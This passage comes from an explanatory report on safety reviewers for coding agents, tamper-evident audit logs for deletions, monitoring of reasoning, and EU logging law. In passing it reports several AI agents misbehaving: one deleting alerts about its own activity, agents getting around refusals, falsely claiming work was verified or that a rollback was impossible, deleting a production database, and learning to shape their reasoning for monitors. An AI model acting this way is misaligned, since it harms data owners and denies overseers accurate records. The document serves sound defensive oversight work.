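Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark that pairs programming requests with specific dangers, such as deleting data or leaking a password. The same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, acted as the agent in each of these setups:

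| Setup | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 48.6% |

Auto mode's classifier and Caper's reviewer both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the two rows for Claude Code give a fair comparison of the methods. Because the classifier used Luna instead of an Anthropic model, auto mode's row doesn't show the results customers would normally get.

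The advantage was smaller for deletions. In tasks that risked destroying data, harm occurred in 14.3% of cases with Caper, 13.0% with auto mode and 27.3% without a reviewer. In tasks that risked destroying files, the rate was 10.6% with Caper and 8.5% with a simpler checker based mainly on fixed rules. The best systems differed by only one or two tasks, so these results don't show that Caper is worse, but its overall lead may not apply to cleanup.

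A second test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command. When the reviewer had the report of effects, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the safe versions. Those figures rose to 17.6% and 61.8% without the report, because the reviewer could then only prevent harm by blocking commands broadly. Users will probably switch off a reviewer that blocks that many safe commands.

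Caper cost $0.019 per SABER task, including the agent, compared with $0.006 without a reviewer. Most of the extra cost comes from the reviewing model, since the same reviewer without the report cost $0.017 per task. The median decision took 3.2 seconds. The isolated run added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. With about ten decisions per task, the agent waits roughly 40 seconds in total, which hardly matters in an overnight run.

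Caper can't try out a deletion on another computer. If the agent tries to drop `orders_test` on the company's server, the isolated run shows only a failed connection. The shop could run a database deletion on a branch, or inside a transaction that the harness rolls back, and give the reviewer the row counts. A trial run may reveal little about a script that schedules a deletion for later, and it can't reveal that a colleague needs the database tomorrow.

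### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

A second check helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. If it always makes the same mistakes, it adds nothing.

An agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes if they are similar models. Auto mode's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, and Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent in the stress test. A model that tends to treat an old-looking branch as abandoned may make the same assumption when it reviews the deletion. The stress test didn't compare different pairs of models, so its results don't show how much this contributed to the misses.

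Tests with planted commands may overestimate how well a reviewer model catches wrong deletions. An agent proposes deletions that seem reasonable to it, so the wrong ones tend to be those that a similar model also finds convincing. A planted command wasn't chosen by the agent, so it may be easier to catch.

A reviewer from another company may reduce the overlap, but two models can still make the same mistake if they read the same incomplete text. If compaction has removed the instruction to leave `payments_test` alone, and the harness builds the reviewer's input from the compacted history, neither model can take it into account. The harness should therefore give the reviewer the user's original messages.

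Independent evidence may help more than a different model. In the tests of hidden harm, giving a weaker reviewer an evidence report cut the share of harmless twin tasks it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%. But the share of dangerous tasks in which harm occurred rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. This reviewer didn't use the evidence well enough to prevent more damage, so a designer needs both good evidence and a model that can interpret it.

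The reviewer should also be separate from the agent, because an agent may not correct its own mistake even when shown it. Wu and colleagues tested another system that shows the agent what its command changed and lets it undo the damage. In 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

### Who answers for a wrong approval

A model can't answer for a wrong approval, so responsibility has to rest with the people who chose it, configured it or sold it.

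In an ordinary case, the developer is the least responsible. They may never have chosen automated review, since it is now the default, and they never saw the command. Their responsibility grows if they switch off a protection or override a refusal. Codex's overrides help assign that responsibility because each one applies to a single action that a particular person decided to allow.

The shop's administrator can decide which deletions the reviewer may approve. In Claude Code, administrators can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation, or add rules that block an action even when a user asks for it. An administrator who lets a model approve `DROP DATABASE` on the live server can reasonably be asked to defend that decision. A company should therefore name one person who sets the rules for each shared system and reviews the mistakes.

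The vendor chooses the default, trains the reviewer and knows its measured miss rate. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible, but the default makes it easy to forget. A vendor gains customers when its agents interrupt less, while the customer bears most of the loss from a wrong deletion, so vendors have reason to publish miss rates for deletions specifically, and customers have reason to ask who would pay for the damage before they rely on the reviewer.

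To decide what was at fault after an accidental deletion, the company needs to know what information the reviewing model received. If the harness reported a backup that didn't exist, the harness failed. If the model had accurate information and still approved deleting a colleague's database, the model or its instructions failed. If the administrator's rules permitted the deletion, changing the model won't prevent another one.

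## Keeping a record the agent cannot erase

After a wrong deletion, a company needs to find out which command ran, who approved it and what the reviewer knew, but the same cleanup can destroy that information. In the `orders_test` session, the worker's logs are in the temporary folder that the agent proposes to delete, and the transcript may be an ordinary file under the developer's account.

### How cleanup destroys its own record

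Logs look like temporary files. They grow every day, have names such as `worker.log.3`, and people rarely open them unless something breaks. An agent may delete them to free disk space, just as it deletes old exports, without intending to hide anything. If it empties its workspace at the end of a job, it also deletes the record of what it did there.

An agent may also remove evidence because it interferes with the agent's task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex deleted alerts about its own activity in a cybersecurity test that involved evading defences.

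Scheduled cleanup can also erase the record, though more slowly. If somebody notices a wrong deletion after five weeks, Claude Code's 30-day sweep will already have deleted the transcript. Both the log and the deleted data should stay recoverable for longer than it takes to notice a mistake.

### What a deletion entry should hold

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what each agent did, under whose authority and with what result. Suppose the developer keeps `orders_test` for the customer demonstration and approves its removal the next day. The harness renames the database and blocks its logins, so that an administrator can still restore it for a week. The entry could look like this, with invented details:

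| Field | Entry for `orders_test` |
|---|---|
| Time | 15 September 2026, 16:05:12 UTC |
| Agent and version | Session 4417, harness 2.8.1, model version `m-0901` |
| User and authority | Developer `maria`, through the login `task_4417`, which can change only this database |
| Action and exact target | Rename database 16411 on server `db-2` from `orders_test` to `trash_orders_test` and block logins |
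| Evidence of ownership | The ownership record shows that this session created database 16411 on 14 September at 10:40 |
| Evidence of completion | The end-state check passed, with 500 test orders processed and an empty queue |
| Approval | `maria` approved this action on database 16411 at 16:04:50 |
| Result | Succeeded at 16:05:13, with all 80,500 orders intact |
| Recoverable copy | The renamed database, until 22 September at 16:05 |

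The scheduled job that finally drops the database should write its own entry, because nobody can undo that step.

A deletion log can easily omit the exact target. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft internet standard for identifying agents. The draft's minimum log fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields could show that an agent deleted a database without showing which one.

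One missing log field can make a rule impossible to check. If the shop requires a person to approve every database deletion but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether any deletion followed the rule, even with a million entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule undecidable from the record, rather than obeyed or broken.

They also recommend recording blocked attempts and retries. Without these records, an agent that gets around a refusal by deleting the database's tables appears to be doing ordinary work.

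The approval also needs a trustworthy source. Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. Its agent logs a confirmation in its own chat window, then sends a document to an outside address. The firm's permission server should hold a separate approval naming the recipient and the attachment, but it has none. The chat entry shows only that somebody's account clicked a button, so the firm's claim is false under its own policy. For `orders_test`, a service outside the agent's control should store the approval with the database's internal ID, since a general "yes, clean up" wouldn't be enough.

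As with the ownership record, the harness should write the entry before it sends the command and add the result afterwards. L3M, the Amazon harness, stores its records in the same order. Eisenach and colleagues point out that a crash between an action and the record of its result can leave the outcome unknown. An administrator who finds an entry without a result should therefore check whether the database still exists.

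### Storing the log where the agent can't change it

Append-only storage lets programs add new entries but not change or delete old ones. The shop could run it on a separate machine and give the harness a credential that only allows adding entries. The agent would have no credential for the log.

L3M follows part of this design. Only the harness writes an agent's log, and the log survives when an administrator retires the agent and removes its working folder. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) goes further by moving the log off the agent's machine. A gateway on another computer checks each tool call against a policy and logs its decision, and the agent has no credentials for that computer.

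Delay is a weak reason to avoid such a log. Nian and colleagues found that checking an action before it ran and writing a protected record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. At that rate, an agent that makes 300 calls would lose about two and a half seconds.

A gateway can log only the actions that pass through it. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. An organization that logs deletions at a gateway therefore has to block the agent's other routes to the same data.

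### A chain of three entries

An administrator may still be able to edit an append-only log, and so may anyone who steals the administrator's password. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different hash. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

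hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of entry n. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, traces the method to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

This chain has three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop the server and the worker | 0000 | 7c1e |
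| 2 | Rename `orders_test` | 7c1e | 94ab |
| 3 | Delete the temporary folder | 94ab | e20d |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 to read "Rename `stock_test`". Its hash becomes, say, 3f58, but entry 3 still contains 94ab as the previous hash. A program that recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch.

An intruder could hide the change by recomputing every hash from entry 2 onwards. To prevent this, the harness can use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of this method against 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs. These included changing an entry, removing one from the middle, swapping two and forging a hash. The keyed chain exposed all 500 attempts.

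The chain alone cannot reveal that entries were cut from the end of the log, which none of those attempts did. If somebody removes entry 3 from the example, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the record no longer shows that the temporary folder was deleted. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes an audit log for AI systems that design genetic material, explains that a shortened chain looks the same as a log that was always short. Storing the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else makes the cut detectable. If a separate service holds "3 entries, latest hash e20d", a two-entry log ending in 94ab will not match.

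Entries added since the last outside copy remain unprotected. A harness that sends the latest hash once an hour could lose up to an hour of entries without anyone noticing, so it should also send the hash after every irreversible deletion.

The outside copy helps little if the same administrator controls it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an outsider still has to trust whoever runs an append-only log. The shop could send its hashes to a public timestamping service or another company without sharing the log entries. A hash chain can't restore what somebody changed, so the shop also needs a second copy of the log.

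### What a valid chain can leave out

A hash chain protects the harness's log entries from undetected changes, but it doesn't ensure that the entries are accurate or complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents and explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then making aider's harness falsify its own record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

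Records can have gaps without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this kind affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

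Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. People flagged 37% of logs with one planted change as altered, and wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered logs. The best of three models caught 49% of the altered logs, with a 5% false alarm rate.

A second record, kept by a separate program outside the harness, worked much better. Dai and colleagues used this program to log all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared the two records, counting anything found only in the outside record as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as an invention or a change. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also caught all 28 of aider's false records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results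 may not carry over to agents that run for days.

The database server can write the second record for `orders_test`. PostgreSQL doesn't log `DROP DATABASE` by default, but an administrator can turn this logging on, and an ordinary login can't turn it off. A nightly program could then compare the server's log with the harness's entries.

Suppose the harness log shows three dropped databases and the server log shows four. The agent may have dropped the fourth without going through the harness, the harness may have lost an entry, or a colleague may have used the same login. Giving each task its own login makes the last explanation much less likely.

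The comparison also limits what the shop can truthfully claim. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that one confirmed exception disproves a claim such as "a person approves every deletion", if the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the shop also needs evidence that no deletion went unrecorded. The agent's own log can't provide that evidence, however well the shop protects the log.

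### Commands, reasoning and later explanations

An agent's commands and their results are the best evidence of what happened, especially if a separate system recorded them, but they rarely show why the agent acted. An agent would run the same `DROP DATABASE` command whether it mistook a colleague's database for its own or knew whose it was.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a record of it can help detect misconduct. In OpenAI's tests, another model, GPT-5 Thinking, was on average substantially better at detecting an agent's misconduct when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and final answers.

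In a version of the test with planted user edits, the monitor performed much better on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5 when it could see only the models' reasoning. The score depends on both catching bad runs and passing good ones, so a monitor can't raise it by flagging every run. OpenAI attributes the improvement to Sol's more explicit descriptions of planned deletions and reversions. It cautions that destructive actions became easier to observe but did not necessarily become more common.

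There is good reason to save the agent's reasoning with each deletion entry, because it can show why a mistaken deletion happened. If the agent wrote "this is the copy I made this morning" just before it deleted a colleague's database, the team learns that it needs a better ownership check. If the model provider supplies only a summary of the reasoning, the harness should label it as a summary.

Written reasoning can still omit what influenced the model. In tests with moral questions, Sol often didn't mention the user's suggested answer even when that answer had affected its conclusion. In some runs with broken tools, it planned in its reasoning to disclose the failure, but its final answer presented unverified work as complete. An investigator should therefore compare the reasoning with the commands the agent ran and its final answer.

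A model might also learn to shape its reasoning for whoever reads it. OpenAI measured a related ability by instructing models to write their reasoning under constraints, such as avoiding certain words. Sol succeeded in 1.3% of reasoning texts about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. At those rates, models would probably find it hard to disguise their reasoning, but the increase is a reason not to rely on the reasoning alone.

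The agent's later explanation is the weakest of these sources. When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model generates new text from the question and whatever remains of the session in its context. The harness has no record of the computation that led to the original command, and the new text may not describe it. A leading question such as "Why did you ignore my rules?" can also lead the model to agree that it ignored them.

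The "confession" from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database is text of this kind. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but a different model could probably have written the same sentence after reading the transcript, since the task was in staging and the damage was in production. Any reasoning saved before the deletion would be better evidence, as would the commands showing whether the agent had looked up what the volume contained.

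An agent's later explanations are still useful as leads. When a user challenged Sol about the equation it claimed to have verified, Sol found that its script had assigned the expected answer, and anyone could then check the script. The Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible was also easy to check, and it was wrong.

Readers tend to give an agent's words too much weight. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, three models judged which of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's statements. They overestimated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. An incident report should therefore give the source of each claim, such as the database server, the harness or the model.

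### Erasing personal data without breaking the log

Suppose a customer, Anna, asks a shop to erase her data. An agent runs `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email = 'anna@example.com'`, and the harness copies the command into its permanent log, so Anna's email address remains in the log after it has been deleted from the database.

Ding and colleagues describe this as a direct conflict, because erasing data on request breaks the rule that the log can't be changed. They also warn that deleted information can survive in summaries, search indexes and other copies made from the original. If the shop copies its log to a second company, it has to arrange erasure there too.

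The simplest solution is to keep personal details out of the log. The entry could contain the erasure request number, the table name and the number of rows deleted. Zhao recommends that an independent record hold only the fields an auditor needs to check the rule, with limits on who can read it and for how long. But leaving out personal details makes some mistakes harder to investigate. If the agent deletes the wrong Anna's records, a row count won't reveal it, so the shop may need to keep a customer number in the log for as long as someone could still complain.

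If the harness can't leave a detail out, it can again encrypt it with a separate key for each customer and include only a hash of the encrypted text in the chain. An administrator can then delete Anna's text and key, and the chain remains valid because the hash stays. Kodathala's system also clears encrypted contents without deleting the rows that held them. Hashing the address directly would be less safe, because someone with a list of likely addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

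### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a log that contains personal data, including the developer's login name. Several of its principles affect the design:

- Under purpose limitation, a company that collects logs for security can't freely reuse them for something incompatible, such as ranking its developers.
- Data minimisation limits the log to what that purpose requires.
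- Storage limitation, the rule that also applies to quarantine folders, means that the log needs an end date.
- Integrity and confidentiality require protection against unauthorised access and accidental loss.
- Accountability requires the company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the other principles, which is a reason to keep some record of each deletion.

The right to erasure has exceptions that let a company keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. These exceptions cover only the necessary data, so they may justify keeping a record of the deletion but not a full copy of the customer's file.

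The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. A system could therefore meet the logging requirement even if its logs can't show who approved a deletion.

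Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

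Like Article 14, these duties have been postponed, and they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. They would not normally apply to the agent that tests the orders database, but the GDPR would if the agent's log contained real customers' details.

The agent that sorts job applications would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, which sets a six-month minimum for keeping its logs. If its platform deletes transcripts after 30 days and the shop has no other copy of the logs, the shop loses them about five months too early. If a rejected applicant asks for erasure after two months, the shop may have to delete the CV, but it can probably keep a log entry with a candidate number, the time of the decision and the version of the system. It should ask a lawyer which fields it needs, because data protection law overrides the six-month minimum where the two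 conflict.

When the retention period ends, the shop has to delete the log too. The agent shouldn't do this, even if it handles every other kind of cleanup. A separate job, under an account the agent can't use, can delete the expired entries and record how many it deleted and which dates they covered. If the job also keeps the hash of the last entry it deleted, an auditor can still verify the rest of the chain.
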